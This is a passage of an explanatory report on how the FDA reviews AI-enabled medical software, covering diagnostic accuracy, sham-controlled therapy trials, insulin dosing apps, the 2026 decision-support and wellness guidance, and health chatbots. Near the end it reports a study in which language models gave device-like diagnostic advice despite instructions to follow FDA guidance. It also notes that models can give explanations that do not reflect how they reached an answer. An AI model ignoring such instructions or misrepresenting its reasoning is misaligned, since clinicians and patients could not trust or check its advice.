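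The FDA reasoned that "no result" could still lead to faster testing and referral. That is possible, but the study ended with the specialist's assessment, so it could not show whether families in ordinary clinics would get that assessment sooner. The agency also compared the average age at diagnosis in the study, 2.8 years, with a national average of 4.3 years. This comparison favors the device because the study excluded children aged six or older, which lowered its average.

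The company had to reach a positive predictive value above 65% and a negative predictive value above 85%. It had to report how many children got no result, but the study set no maximum, so a company can improve its device's accuracy by giving no result in more of the difficult cases. *Digital Health Technologies*, a policy from the insurer BlueCross BlueShield of South Carolina, also criticizes the study for losing about 40% of the enrolled children before it ended, and says it is unclear whether clinicians should use the device to confirm autism or to rule it out.

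*Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* reports that the company adjusted the device's thresholds in 2023. Salomon and colleagues (2025) examined the first 254 prescriptions filled after authorization in *An analysis of the real world performance of an artificial intelligence based autism diagnostic*. In this ordinary use, the device gave an answer more often, for 63% of the children, and its positive predictive value rose from 81% to 92%.

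Most of that rise probably came from the choice of children, about 55% of whom had autism, compared with 29% in the original study. The sensitivity and specificity, which *Systematic Review of Autism in Women* reports as 99.1% and 81.6%, had barely changed. With their original values, the positive predictive value among the children who got an answer would still have been about 91%.

In April 2025 the FDA cleared a predetermined change control plan that covers adjusting the device's thresholds, retraining its model and adding questions. According to Innolitics' *Canvas Dx*, the threshold changes are meant to give more children an answer while maintaining or improving the predictive values. If autism is more common among the children in the new data, the company could meet that goal even if the software wrongly labels a larger share of children without autism as having it.

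An indeterminate result can also carry some information. *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* describes reports that grade these results as low, moderate or high likelihood of autism. A clinic with a long waiting list could use the grades to decide whom to see first, but sending the "low" group home would treat an indeterminate result as a negative one.

### An eye test without a specialist reader

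Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. IDx-DR checks for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. Staff at a primary-care clinic photograph the retinas, and the software determines whether the patient needs an eye specialist, without needing a specialist to read the photographs.

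The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary-care sites. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after brief training, and an expert reading center provided the reference standard from more detailed images. The software flagged 173 of 198 people with more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of 621 without it, a specificity of 89.5%. Both exceeded the minimums of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set in advance. About 4% of patients got no result because the software could not use their images.

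Since doctors would not be reading the photographs, the company did not need to show that the software helped them do it better. The quality of the photographs mattered more. The special controls require a training program for staff, evidence that they can use the device properly afterward, and data on how results vary with the operator and the camera.

IDx-DR's sensitivity is almost the same as ContaCT's, but a radiologist still reads the brain scans that ContaCT fails to flag, while a patient whom IDx-DR wrongly clears may not have another eye test for a year. IDx-DR is designed to avoid missing disease that needs a specialist, even if that means some unnecessary referrals, which affected about one in ten people without the disease. The design also relies on patients returning for their next test, and on retinopathy usually progressing slowly enough for that test to catch a miss.

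The labeling must warn that the software provides only a screening diagnosis, that follow-up is critical, and that the result does not cover other diseases. For example, someone with a negative result can still have glaucoma.

A less accurate test may still find more disease if more people take it. In a 2024 randomized trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes, everyone offered an autonomous eye test at their diabetes clinic completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had an exam within six months. Only 64% of those who tested positive on the software then saw a specialist for the follow-up they needed. The participants were younger than the adults for whom the FDA had authorized IDx-DR, so the trial is stronger evidence for offering tests in clinics than for the FDA's authorization for adults.

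### "Aid to diagnosis" and "not for ruling out disease"

Software that is an "aid to diagnosis" provides one piece of evidence, and a clinician makes the decision. *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, an FDA rule in the eCFR, leaves both the diagnosis and the patient's care to the clinical user. The FDA accepted DermaSensor's specificity of 20.7% partly because the device is an aid to diagnosis. If a clinic refers every patient with a positive result, it gets the device's standalone accuracy, without any benefit from a doctor's judgment.

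"Not for ruling out disease" means a negative result is not enough reason to stop investigating. Suppose a doctor is worried about a mole and plans to refer the patient, then gets a "Monitor" result and cancels the referral. If the mole is a melanoma, the device has turned a correct decision into a missed cancer, as in the 49 decisions in the reader study.

Doctors should not treat a negative DermaSensor result as conclusive, but this instruction is hard to follow because a negative result is much more informative than a positive one. About 14% of the lesions in the main study were high-risk. A positive result raised the chance that a lesion was high-risk only to 17%, while a negative one lowered it to 3.4%, a figure the company also gives in its study summary.

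In *Supporting Specialty Workflows With Objective Skin Cancer Risk Assessment*, DermaSensor advises using its device to help decide on a referral, "not to diagnose or rule out skin cancer". In practice, a doctor who decides against a referral because of a negative result has come close to ruling out cancer. The distinction protects patients only if the doctor monitors the lesion and refers the patient if it changes.

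Canvas Dx can help a clinician rule out autism, but its labeling warns that a child with a negative result may still develop signs of autism later. The clinician therefore has to consider the child's history and behavior as well as the result.

In April 2022 the FDA warned that some healthcare providers might not realize that triage software for stroke is meant for prioritizing scans, not for diagnosis. These programs may not examine every artery in which a blockage can occur, so a scan without an alert still needs a prompt reading. A doctor who mistakes a missing alert for a normal result could send home a patient whose stroke was still treatable.

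Makers may also seek uses that their current labels exclude. DermaSensor (2026) lists a study of the device for triaging lesions that patients rather than doctors identified. Patients may point out many more harmless spots than doctors would, so the predictive values from the original study might not apply.

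## What therapeutic software must show

The maker of treatment software has to find out whether patients got better and whether the software was the reason. A maker can test diagnostic software on stored scans because each scan has a right answer. A lesson on coping with anxiety has no such answer, and an insulin dose is right only if the patient's blood sugar ends up in the target range.

### Why trials need a sham

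People often seek help for depression when they feel worst, so many would feel better six weeks later without treatment. Others improve because they expect to, or because a researcher checks on them by phone every week. The FDA's November 2025 committee paper describes this placebo response as high in behavioral health studies. Most trials in the field therefore randomly assign patients to the software or a comparison group.

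The measured benefit of an app can depend heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose depression scores fall by ten points among people who use an app, by seven among people who use a sham app, and by three among people on a waiting list. Patients gain seven points by using the app instead of waiting, but only three of those points, the difference between the app and the sham, come from the therapy in it. A company that claims to have a treatment has to show that the therapy contributes to the improvement.

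A good sham matches the real app in everything except the therapy. The FDA's examples include similar time on task, ease of use, sounds, images and game mechanics. If the sham is duller, people may drop out of the sham group or realize they are in it.

Blinding means keeping participants, and the staff who rate their symptoms, from knowing who received the real treatment. It can fail even in a well-designed trial. In the trial of a headset that treats depression with a weak electric current, 63.5% of the active group had skin redness, compared with 18.5% of the sham group, according to Innolitics' *Flow FL-100*. Participants with red skin could guess their group, which could affect how they rated their mood.

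Researchers can check for this by asking participants at the end which treatment they think they had. The makers of another depression stimulator, Proliv Rx, checked at the start instead. In its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*, the FDA gave the early check as one reason for moderate uncertainty about the device's benefit.

A sham version of a chatbot is especially hard to design. At the November 2025 meeting, Pamela Scott asked the FDA's advisers what the ideal sham for a therapy chatbot would be, according to the transcript. A sham that chats warmly about the weather might make a lonely person feel better, while one that gives curt replies would be easy to recognize as a sham.

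### Behavioral therapy as an addition to care

Most mental health treatment programs the FDA has authorized belong to one device type, the computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders (21 CFR 882.5801). Scott's slides list programs of this type for substance use, insomnia, anxiety, and depression, including depression after childbirth.

The regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders*, defines these devices as "prescription only" and as an addition to clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. A program that people buy for themselves and use alone does not fit this definition, even if it works well.

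The FDA listed three risks for this type of device and matched each to special controls. It requires clinical data, software testing and labeling to address the risk of ineffective treatment. Software testing and labeling address failures that delay access, and labeling alone addresses use errors. The labeling must warn that the program is not a standalone therapy and does not replace the patient's medication.

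The clinical data must describe a validated model of therapy for the disorder and show that the program delivers it effectively. The regulation does not require a sham control, blinding or a minimum benefit. The FDA decides what to accept on these points in each review, and the evidence for two products of this type differs considerably.

The first was reSET, for substance use disorders. Innolitics reproduces the FDA's summary of the reSET trial, in which 507 people in outpatient treatment received either usual care or the program with two fewer hours of face-to-face therapy a week. In the last four weeks, the estimated abstinence rate was 29.7% with the program and 16.0% without it.

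Everyone in the trial knew which group they were in. Only the program group could earn rewards, usually worth about a dollar, for finishing lessons and passing drug tests. The trial therefore can't separate the benefit of the lessons from that of the rewards. The FDA dealt with this by authorizing the program for use alongside a reward system.

The program also seemed to make one group worse. Among the 108 people who mainly used opioids, the abstinence rate was 5.7% with the program and 15.9% without it. This may be a chance result, since the researchers analyzed five groups by substance and this one was small, or these patients may have needed the therapy hours that the program replaced. The FDA excluded them from the indications for use. The average benefit had hidden this possible harm, and testing the software alone could not have revealed it.

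### Rejoyn and its sham

Rejoyn, which the FDA cleared in March 2024 with reSET as its predicate, had a more rigorous trial. Patients already taking an antidepressant use the phone app for six weeks, completing 18 memory exercises with pictures of emotional faces and 18 short lessons based on cognitive behavioral therapy.

The summary that Otsuka, the maker, submitted to the FDA describes a trial of 386 people. Half used the program, and the other half used a sham for the same length of time, memorizing shapes instead of faces and getting no lessons. Neither group knew what the researchers expected to find. Everyone stayed on their antidepressant. Assessors rated symptoms on a scale from 0 to 60, and the average score at the start was about 28.

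| Result after six weeks | Rejoyn | Sham |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in depression score | 9.03 points | 7.25 points |
| Score fell by at least half | 28.4% | 20.4% |
| Average fall on the patients' own questionnaire | 6.68 points | 5.10 points |

The sham group improved 80% as much as the Rejoyn group. Without a sham group, Otsuka could have reported a nine-point improvement, and nobody could have known that the program accounted for less than two points of it. The trial of Akili's game for adults with attention deficit had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of any improvement the game caused.

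Rejoyn also narrowly missed its main target. If the program were no better than the sham, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 5.7% of the time, above the 4.9% limit the researchers had set. This analysis covered the 354 people who had used their app and given at least one later score. In an analysis of all 386, with statistical estimates for the missing scores, the difference was 2.12 points and would have met the limit. The patients' questionnaire scores also favored Rejoyn, but the researchers did not adjust for the number of outcomes they tested. By week ten, the difference on the main scale had shrunk to about one point.

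The program probably has a small benefit, and the FDA cleared it. Clearing it as an addition to medication is defensible, especially as the investigators attributed no side effects to the program, but clearing it as a replacement would be much harder to defend. Everyone in the trial took an antidepressant, so the results don't show what happens to a patient who stops taking one because the app seems to be enough.

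Patients in the trial also had more support than many would get from a busy doctor. Researchers phoned or video-called them every week and reminded them about missed sessions. During the six weeks, six people in the Rejoyn group and nine in the sham group reported clinically important suicidal thoughts or behavior. Outside the trial, Rejoyn does not monitor symptoms and cannot alert the prescriber, and, unlike reSET, it has no portal where a clinician can follow the patient's progress.

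### UpDoc: a chatbot and a dose calculator

Insulin software is easier to evaluate in one respect, because a blood test can show whether it worked. Expectations alone affect blood sugar less than they affect how people report their mood, although people in a study may still eat better or take their medicine more reliably. But the dangers of insulin software are more immediate, because an overdose can take effect within hours.

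On December 23, 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Patients can report their blood sugar, meals, symptoms and doses by voice or text. In a June 2026 announcement, UpDoc (2026) called the app the first cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models".

This conflicts with Mesko's statement that the FDA had authorized no device with a large language model by September 2026. The FDA's public documents don't settle the matter, because they mention a "Conversation Service" but no language model. If the company's description is right, the FDA has cleared a device that contains a language model, but not one in which the model decides on treatment. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, explains that the model handles the conversation while a locked algorithm sets the dose.

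FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc describes how the two parts work with the clinician:

1. A clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar and the rule for adjusting the dose. The clinician also sets instructions for high or low blood sugar and related symptoms.
2. The patient reports readings and other information to the app, which can also receive readings from a glucose meter or sensor.
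3. A separate program calculates the next dose from this information and the clinician's rule. The same inputs always produce the same dose.
4. The app gives the patient the new dose, and the patient injects it.

By default, each adjustment can change the dose by at most 20%, although the clinician can choose another limit. The plan may allow an increase every three days, so a patient who starts on 20 units could be on about 41 units within two weeks, after four increases of 20%. Over that period, the clinician's maximum dose is a more important safeguard than the percentage limit.

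According to the company's own summary in FDA (2025), the app also locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention if they report a symptom that the clinician's plan does not cover. Repeated dose reductions prompt a review by the clinician. The app is available only by prescription.

A fixed algorithm prevents the software from improvising a dose, but it can't correct a wrong input. If a patient reports a blood sugar of 113 and the app records 213, the algorithm correctly applies the clinician's rule to the wrong number and raises the dose. The FDA's decision summary doesn't give figures for how often the conversational part records a number wrongly. It refers to software testing and to studies in which patients and clinicians completed the critical tasks safely, but it lists clinical studies as "Not applicable".

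UpDoc did not need a clinical study of its own because it went through 510(k) clearance as a drug-dose calculator. The FDA has no separate regulation for drug-dose calculators, so it files them under 21 CFR 868.1890, which covers the "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", a device that works out normal lung function from standard equations. Software for treating burns is in the same group, according to Innolitics' *21 CFR 868.1890*. These products have little in common medically, but all of them put a patient's data into a formula. The regulation puts them in class II but has no special controls for insulin.

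The evidence therefore had to come from the comparison with a predicate. UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, which also adjusts insulin for people with type 2 diabetes. In a six-month randomized trial, d-Nav lowered patients' average blood sugar more than the comparison group's care did, and the groups showed no statistically significant difference in episodes of low blood sugar. NICE's *Clinical and technical evidence*, a review by the body that assesses treatments for England's health service, notes that researchers had tested d-Nav's handheld device but not its phone app.

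The patients in that trial also had frequent contact with healthcare providers. Healio's *Insulin dosing system associated with 1% HbA1c reduction in type 2 diabetes* (2019) quotes two Cambridge doctors who warned that many clinics would struggle to provide so much contact. The trial is reasonable evidence that weekly adjustments by an algorithm can work, but weaker evidence for UpDoc, where patients report their data in conversation and may have less help from staff.

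The FDA also agreed in advance that UpDoc may add languages, such as Spanish and Mandarin, and mealtime insulin calculations without a new submission. The company must keep the dosing logic deterministic and pass tests it has already specified. These conditions protect the calculation well, but adding a language mainly changes the conversation, where a misunderstood number could enter the system.

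### Dexcom Smart Basal and the 96.5% figure

A month before UpDoc, the FDA cleared Dexcom Smart Basal, which does a similar job. It recommends a daily dose of long-acting insulin to adults with type 2 diabetes, based on their logged doses and readings from a sensor under the skin. A clinician prescribes it and sets the starting and maximum doses.

In Dexcom's clinical study, clinicians accepted 387 of the software's 401 recommendations (96.5%) without modification, according to the FDA summary in Innolitics' *Dexcom Smart Basal*. They changed 13 of the other 14 because an outage had cut the software off from the data it needed.

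In the remaining case, a patient had logged the same dose twice, and the software recommended no insulin at all. A clinician noticed and overrode the recommendation. Study staff reviewed every recommendation before passing it on to the patient, but Dexcom's commercial product sends recommendations to the patient's phone. The study therefore tested the algorithm with a safeguard that patients at home do not have. Dexcom later changed the algorithm to handle such errors better, but tested the changes only in simulations.

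A high acceptance rate also doesn't prove that the doses were right, because clinicians may have seen no reason to question a plausible dose. The patients' blood sugar is better evidence. It was in the target range 31% of the time before the study and 52% afterward. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the software did better than a clinician adjusting the dose in the usual way. Three of the patients had not been taking long-acting insulin before, and almost any sensible dose would probably have helped them.

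None of the 14 patients had a severe episode of low blood sugar. But even if such episodes affected nearly one patient in five, there would be a 5% chance that a group this small had none. The study could detect a large benefit but could easily miss an uncommon danger.

Smart Basal had to meet requirements that did not apply to UpDoc. The FDA reviewed it as an "insulin therapy adjustment device" (21 CFR 862.1358). The special controls for this device type require "robust data demonstrating the clinical validity" of the recommendations and prohibit using the software to deliver insulin automatically.

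The requirement for robust data is flexible. DreaMed Advisor Pro, the first device of this type, recommends changes to a patient's insulin plan, and a physician approves, rejects or modifies them. Innolitics describes a study of one later version in which 17 experts reviewed data from 15 patients. The software agreed with the experts about whether to raise or lower insulin as much as they agreed with each other. Makers usually test diagnostic software this way, by comparing it with expert opinion. The method suits a product used by physicians, but it does not show that patients' blood sugar improved.

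### Pumps that act by themselves

Automated insulin systems work without anyone approving each dose. A sensor measures blood sugar, software calculates how much insulin the patient needs, and a pump delivers it. The first such software the FDA cleared for type 2 diabetes was Insulet's SmartAdjust, which was already available for type 1.

Even these systems leave some decisions to the patient. According to Innolitics, Insulet's Omnipod 5 suggests a dose for a meal, which the patient can deliver, change or cancel. Between meals, the automated mode adjusts the insulin without the patient's confirmation. The patient can still respond to feeling shaky or to an alarm, but by then the insulin is already in the body.

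Automation can reduce some risks while adding others. An automated pump can cut back insulin overnight, when neither the patient nor a doctor is watching, whereas a patient can't undo a long-acting injection. But an automated system depends more heavily on its sensor, and European Rule 22 puts such closed-loop systems in the highest risk class.

### Diagnosis and treatment compared

The table describes typical products, and several of the devices above are exceptions to it.

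| | Diagnostic software | Therapeutic software |
|---|---|---|
| Main harm | A missed condition or a false alarm | Treatment that fails, has side effects or sets the wrong dose |
| Usual evidence | Sensitivity and specificity, sometimes with reader studies | Changes in symptoms, or in a measurement such as blood sugar |
| Comparator | A reference standard, such as a biopsy | A sham, usual care, or the patient's own earlier condition |
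| Usual label limits | Not for diagnosis on its own or for ruling out disease | Not a standalone therapy or a replacement for medication |
| Prescriber's task | Choose whom to test and weigh the result against other findings | Confirm the diagnosis, set limits and check whether the patient improves |
| How errors come to light | A later test or a specialist contradicts the result | The patient gets worse or fails to improve, or has a side effect |

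Only a comparison between groups can distinguish a weak treatment from bad luck, so one patient who is still depressed after six weeks with Rejoyn does not prove an error.

Insulin errors show up sooner, in the patient's next readings, but people may blame a large meal instead of the software. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database holds about 1,400 reports on drug-dose calculators since 2021. Most concern lost wireless connections or general software problems, and only four mention an error in calculating a dose. Such errors may be rare, but patients and doctors also probably report an obvious problem like a lost connection more readily than a dose that was somewhat too high.

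### When one error feeds the next

The comparison works less well for software that diagnoses a condition and then treats it. Jay Gupta, an FDA official, described two such designs to the advisory committee. In one, the software makes a diagnosis and the patient starts therapy with little or no involvement from a clinician. In the other, the software keeps reassessing the patient's symptoms and changing the therapy.

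Suppose a company sells a product that combines a depression test with a therapy program. Of the 1,000 people who use the product, 200 have depression. The test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In a separate trial, the therapy helped 40% of people whose depression a psychiatrist had confirmed.

The test correctly identifies 180 people with depression and misses 20. It also wrongly identifies 80 others as depressed, so 260 people start therapy. If the therapy helps 40% of the 180 and none of the 80, it helps 72 people, or 28% of those who start it. Some of the 80 may have another illness that goes untreated for longer. Both of the company's studies were accurate, but neither measured how the combined product would perform.

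Continual reassessment adds another problem because the software also measures its own success. A patient who is getting worse might give shorter answers and stop mentioning distressing thoughts. If the software classifies this as improvement, it may offer less support, and it will record that the patient is recovering. Similarly, if an insulin pump's faulty sensor reads too high, the pump delivers more insulin, and the display may continue to show high blood sugar while the patient's real level falls.

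Finding such errors requires an independent measurement of the outcome. A diabetic patient can get one by pricking a finger and testing the blood. A trial of a therapy program would need assessors who talk to the patients without seeing the software's scores. It should also enroll people the way the product would, including those it misdiagnoses. Separate tests of the diagnosis's accuracy and the therapy's effectiveness are still useful because they show which part failed, but they can't replace a test of the whole product.

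### A difference in evidence, not in law

The US legal definition of a device covers both diagnosis and treatment, and the same risk classes, routes to market and test for prescription status apply to each. The headings in the regulations don't reliably show which of the two a device does. eCFR's *Title 21* puts behavioral therapy programs under "Neurological Therapeutic Devices", but it puts the regulation that covers UpDoc, which tells patients how much insulin to inject, under "Diagnostic Devices".

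The FDA asks for different evidence from different therapeutic software. Special controls make some of that evidence a legal requirement, but the FDA writes them for one device type at a time. The choice of predicate, the older device used for comparison, can therefore matter as much as the software's purpose. For example, UpDoc and Dexcom's Smart Basal both adjust insulin for adults with type 2 diabetes, within limits a clinician sets. Dexcom had to supply clinical data because of Smart Basal's device type, while UpDoc could rely on its similarity to an older calculator.

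## Decision support, wellness products and chatbots that escape device review

Software that lists likely diagnoses may need no FDA review if it is meant for doctors, but it is legally a device if it is meant for patients. Congress exempted some software for clinicians because they can check its advice, and the FDA does not review some other products because it considers them low-risk. Neither reason fits general-purpose chatbots well. They answer medical questions from anyone, and their makers say the answers are only information.

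### Advice that a clinician can check

Clinical decision support is software that helps people make decisions about a patient's care, for example by warning a doctor that two drugs interact. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes such software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The examples below come from FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance on how the agency interprets the law.

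| Criterion | Example that meets it | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from sensors | Uses a single blood glucose result from the patient's record | Checks a glucose sensor's readings every 30 minutes for low blood sugar |
| It displays, analyzes or prints medical information | Uses the patient's diagnosis and published treatment guidelines | Uses genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation |
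| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Lists treatment options for a doctor's patient with heart failure | Tells a person with diabetes how much insulin to take at a meal |
| It lets the professional review the basis for the advice instead of relying mainly on the software | Ranks cancer drugs and identifies the studies that best match the patient | Ranks depression treatments without providing the full studies or identifying the best matches |

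The genetic program would probably also fail the criterion on patterns, because the FDA counts genetic sequences as patterns. The agency gives no clear example of software that fails only the criterion on medical information.

Software has to meet all four criteria to be exempt from device law. One program that meets them uses the diagnosis and test results in a patient's record to list treatments for end-stage kidney disease. It shows the doctor which guidelines it applied, how the patient matches them, and whether any expected information was missing. The decision is not urgent, so the doctor has time to read the explanation and disagree.

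Most AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list analyze images, so they can't use this exclusion. Even a phone photo counts as a medical image if software analyzes it for a medical purpose, so a mole-checking app would be a device even if only dermatologists used it. Software can use a radiologist's written report without failing the criterion on images, but a mistake in the report may carry over into the software's advice.

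The exclusion does not cover advice to patients or caregivers. Patients usually can't tell whether a recommendation follows from the guidelines, even if the software shows them the guidelines. The FDA may still choose not to enforce device requirements for a particular patient tool. According to Covington, the agency proposed such a policy for some patient decision support in early drafts of its guidance, but left it out of the final 2022 version and did not restore it in 2026.

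Congress also let the FDA bring excluded software back under device law. To do so, the agency must issue an order, after notice and public comment, finding that the software function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on decision support. Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The FDA made a minor correction on January 29. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), a post on a law firm's blog, compares the old and new versions.

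| Output | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation instead of a list | Device | Enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk score for a specific disease | Device | Enforcement discretion for some scores |
| Advice for a time-critical decision | Device | Still a device, mainly because the clinician lacks time to review the basis for the advice |

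Under the old policy on single recommendations, if only one antibiotic suited a patient, a developer might have had to add worse options to avoid device review. Under the new policy, software can recommend only that antibiotic, or give a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". A clinician must still review the recommendation and make the final decision.

The software may be wrong about which alternatives are improbable. If a patient is tired, a program that lists depression first and thyroid disease second could prompt the doctor to order a blood test. If the program shows only depression, the doctor may not notice that thyroid disease is missing. Covington points out that the FDA does not explain how developers should decide that only one recommendation is clinically appropriate.

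The policy on risk scores depends heavily on timing and data. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours, it is a device that the FDA intends to regulate. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the agency does not say how far ahead software must predict to escape review. One of the agency's acceptable examples estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, which leaves it unclear how the FDA would treat predictions between one day and 90 days ahead.

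The FDA has changed its reasoning about software for urgent decisions more than its policy. In 2022 it held that such software went beyond supporting or providing recommendations. It now emphasizes that a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. Automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, also increases under time pressure. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, therefore remains a device.

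The FDA decided not to enforce the law against some single recommendations and risk scores, but it did not decide that such outputs meet the legal criteria, and it could reverse its enforcement decision. It also issued the new policy without first inviting public comment. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026), a law firm's advisory, raises the possibility of a court challenge for that reason.

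Makary presented the changes as a policy for AI, but the guidance mentions AI only as one of several methods that a developer might describe to clinicians. Arnold & Porter conclude that the FDA still asks whether a clinician can understand the basis for a recommendation, whatever technique produced it. This is hard to judge when a language model makes the recommendation, because it can cite a real guideline and write a convincing explanation even if neither reflects how it arrived at the answer.

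### Sensors sold for wellness

The FDA revised its policy on general wellness products on the same day. *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle. Software of this kind is not a device if its purpose is unrelated to disease. The FDA also does not apply device requirements to certain low-risk products that link healthy habits to a disease, such as an app that promotes exercise to help reduce the risk of high blood pressure.

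The main change concerns wearable sensors. In July 2025, the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, whose wristband estimates blood pressure. The agency said the feature was a medical device because blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing conditions such as hypertension. WHOOP replied that the feature was for wellness and did not diagnose anything. Six months later, the FDA's examples of acceptable wellness products included a wristband that reports blood pressure along with sleep and pulse rate.

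Wellness products may now estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose if the sensor does not pierce the skin and the maker sells the product only for wellness. Any values that resemble clinical readings need validation, which can come from the maker's own tests. The product must not substitute for an authorized device or guide treatment. A glucose sensor with tiny needles does not qualify because it pierces the skin, even if its maker sells it only to people without diabetes curious about how food affects them.

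These conditions restrict what the product can tell its users. It can suggest seeing a health professional, but it can't call a reading abnormal, name a disease or use a clinical threshold. If a wristband shows a blood pressure of 165 over 100, the wearer might recognize this as high, but the product can't label it high without becoming a medical device. Gonzalez and Newberger expect the restriction to confuse consumers. Apple's high blood pressure feature, which went through FDA review, can name the condition and tell the wearer how to check for it.

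The policy may still help some people, because a wristband could alert a wearer to a problem they would never have looked for. It could also falsely reassure someone with hypertension, and keeping the word "hypertension" off the screen does little to prevent this.

AI can also interpret data from a regulated sensor without going through review itself. In 2024 Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give users personalized wellness recommendations. The company said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA, according to MedTech Dive.

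### Enforcement discretion in mental health

The FDA's mental health examples show how small differences in purpose can change a product's legal status. The four apps below might all include the same breathing exercise.

| App | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Gives daily tips to reduce stress | Not a device |
| Tracks sleep, work and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety" | Enforcement discretion |
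| Offers a "Skill of the Day" to people diagnosed with anxiety | Enforcement discretion |
| Provides computerized behavioral therapy for a psychiatric disorder | Regulated device |

The distinction between coping skills and therapy is reasonable for an app that only helps people practice skills they have already learned. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, which might begin with a breathing exercise and go on to discuss a user's trauma or medication. The user would probably not notice when the conversation became treatment.

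Symptom checkers raise a similar problem. FDA's list of software under enforcement discretion includes a program that uses a checklist of common symptoms to suggest possible conditions and when to consult a professional, and another that recommends the most suitable type of health care facility. The agency considers these programs lower-risk, but one that sends a person with appendicitis to a routine clinic could cause serious harm. Covington describes the boundary between symptom checkers like these and regulated decision support for patients as unsettled.

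The FDA also uses enforcement discretion to collect evidence. Its TEMPO pilot lets selected companies offer digital health devices without premarket authorization while they gather data from patients. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice. The pilot could show how such therapy works in ordinary use, but patients receive the treatment before the FDA has reviewed it.

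### Chatbots that offer "information only"

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can upload their health records and ask about test results or prepare for appointments. The company says the product supports medical care and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

As with other software, such a notice does not settle whether a chatbot is a device. A chatbot that its maker advertises for diagnosing rashes would probably be a device even with one. A general assistant that answers an occasional medical question is more like a reference book, and the FDA does not regulate searchable electronic textbooks as devices, because their purpose is reference. A health chatbot that interprets a user's own records falls between these two cases.

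In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), two students argue that ChatGPT Health is already a medical device. They note that the FDA can also consider how customers use a product. OpenAI knows that people ask its chatbots about their health. The students argue that if OpenAI does not prevent people from seeking a diagnosis, that choice is part of the design and therefore evidence of intended use.

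The students may be right, but their argument about missing safeguards could be too broad, because search engine companies also know that people look up symptoms and do not stop them. A stronger reason to treat ChatGPT Health differently is that OpenAI built it for health questions and lets it tailor answers to a person's medical records. A textbook gives every reader the same information and leaves them to decide whether it applies to them.

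In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) simulated clinicians' use of two popular language models to test whether the answers resembled those of a regulated device. Both models readily gave device-like decision support in a range of scenarios, even when instructed to follow the FDA's guidance. This happened most often in simulated emergencies, according to Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, an article from Weissman's institute. The FDA thinks clinicians are least able to check advice in emergencies.

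Whether a model is legally a device depends on its maker's intent as well as its output, so the study does not prove that either model was one. In a preprint the year before, Weissman and colleagues had said that such output violated the FDA's requirements. The published abstract concluded, more defensibly, that the output suggested a need for regulation if health services formally deploy the models. Still, a company that knows its model gives specific diagnoses despite instructions not to will find it harder to argue that it never intended this use.

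Disclaimers about chatbots' limits have also become rarer in their answers. EMARKETER reports a study in which 26% of answers to medical questions contained a disclaimer in 2022, compared with 1% in 2025. Advice to consult a doctor did not count as a disclaimer. A notice in a company's terms of use may therefore be missing from the answers people read.

Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025) argue in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* that device rules should apply to language models that behave like therapists. This would make it harder for a company to avoid regulation through careful wording. But the FDA would need to decide how much therapy-like conversation makes a general assistant a device, since users can get almost any chatbot to discuss their depression.

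European law also considers a product's claims, but it has no equally broad exclusion for decision support. According to *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies*, decision-support software for clinicians falls into at least a moderate risk class in the European Union, and chatbots that claim to give patients medical advice are likely to be on the European market illegally.

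The FDA has shown little interest in acting against general chatbots. In January 2026, Makary told Fox News that the agency would not shut down a service like ChatGPT or Google over one inaccurate result. "We're not going to outrun that lion," he said, but he added that the agency should guard against major safety concerns (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). The FDA's warning letter to WHOOP shows that it can challenge a wellness claim, but the agency later changed its policy, so the letter is a weak precedent for action against chatbots.

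States have been more active than Congress. By the Petrie-Flom count, they have more than 200 statutes on AI, most of them narrow rules on transparency, consumer protection and children's safety. Some may not last, because a December 2025 executive order authorized the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome.

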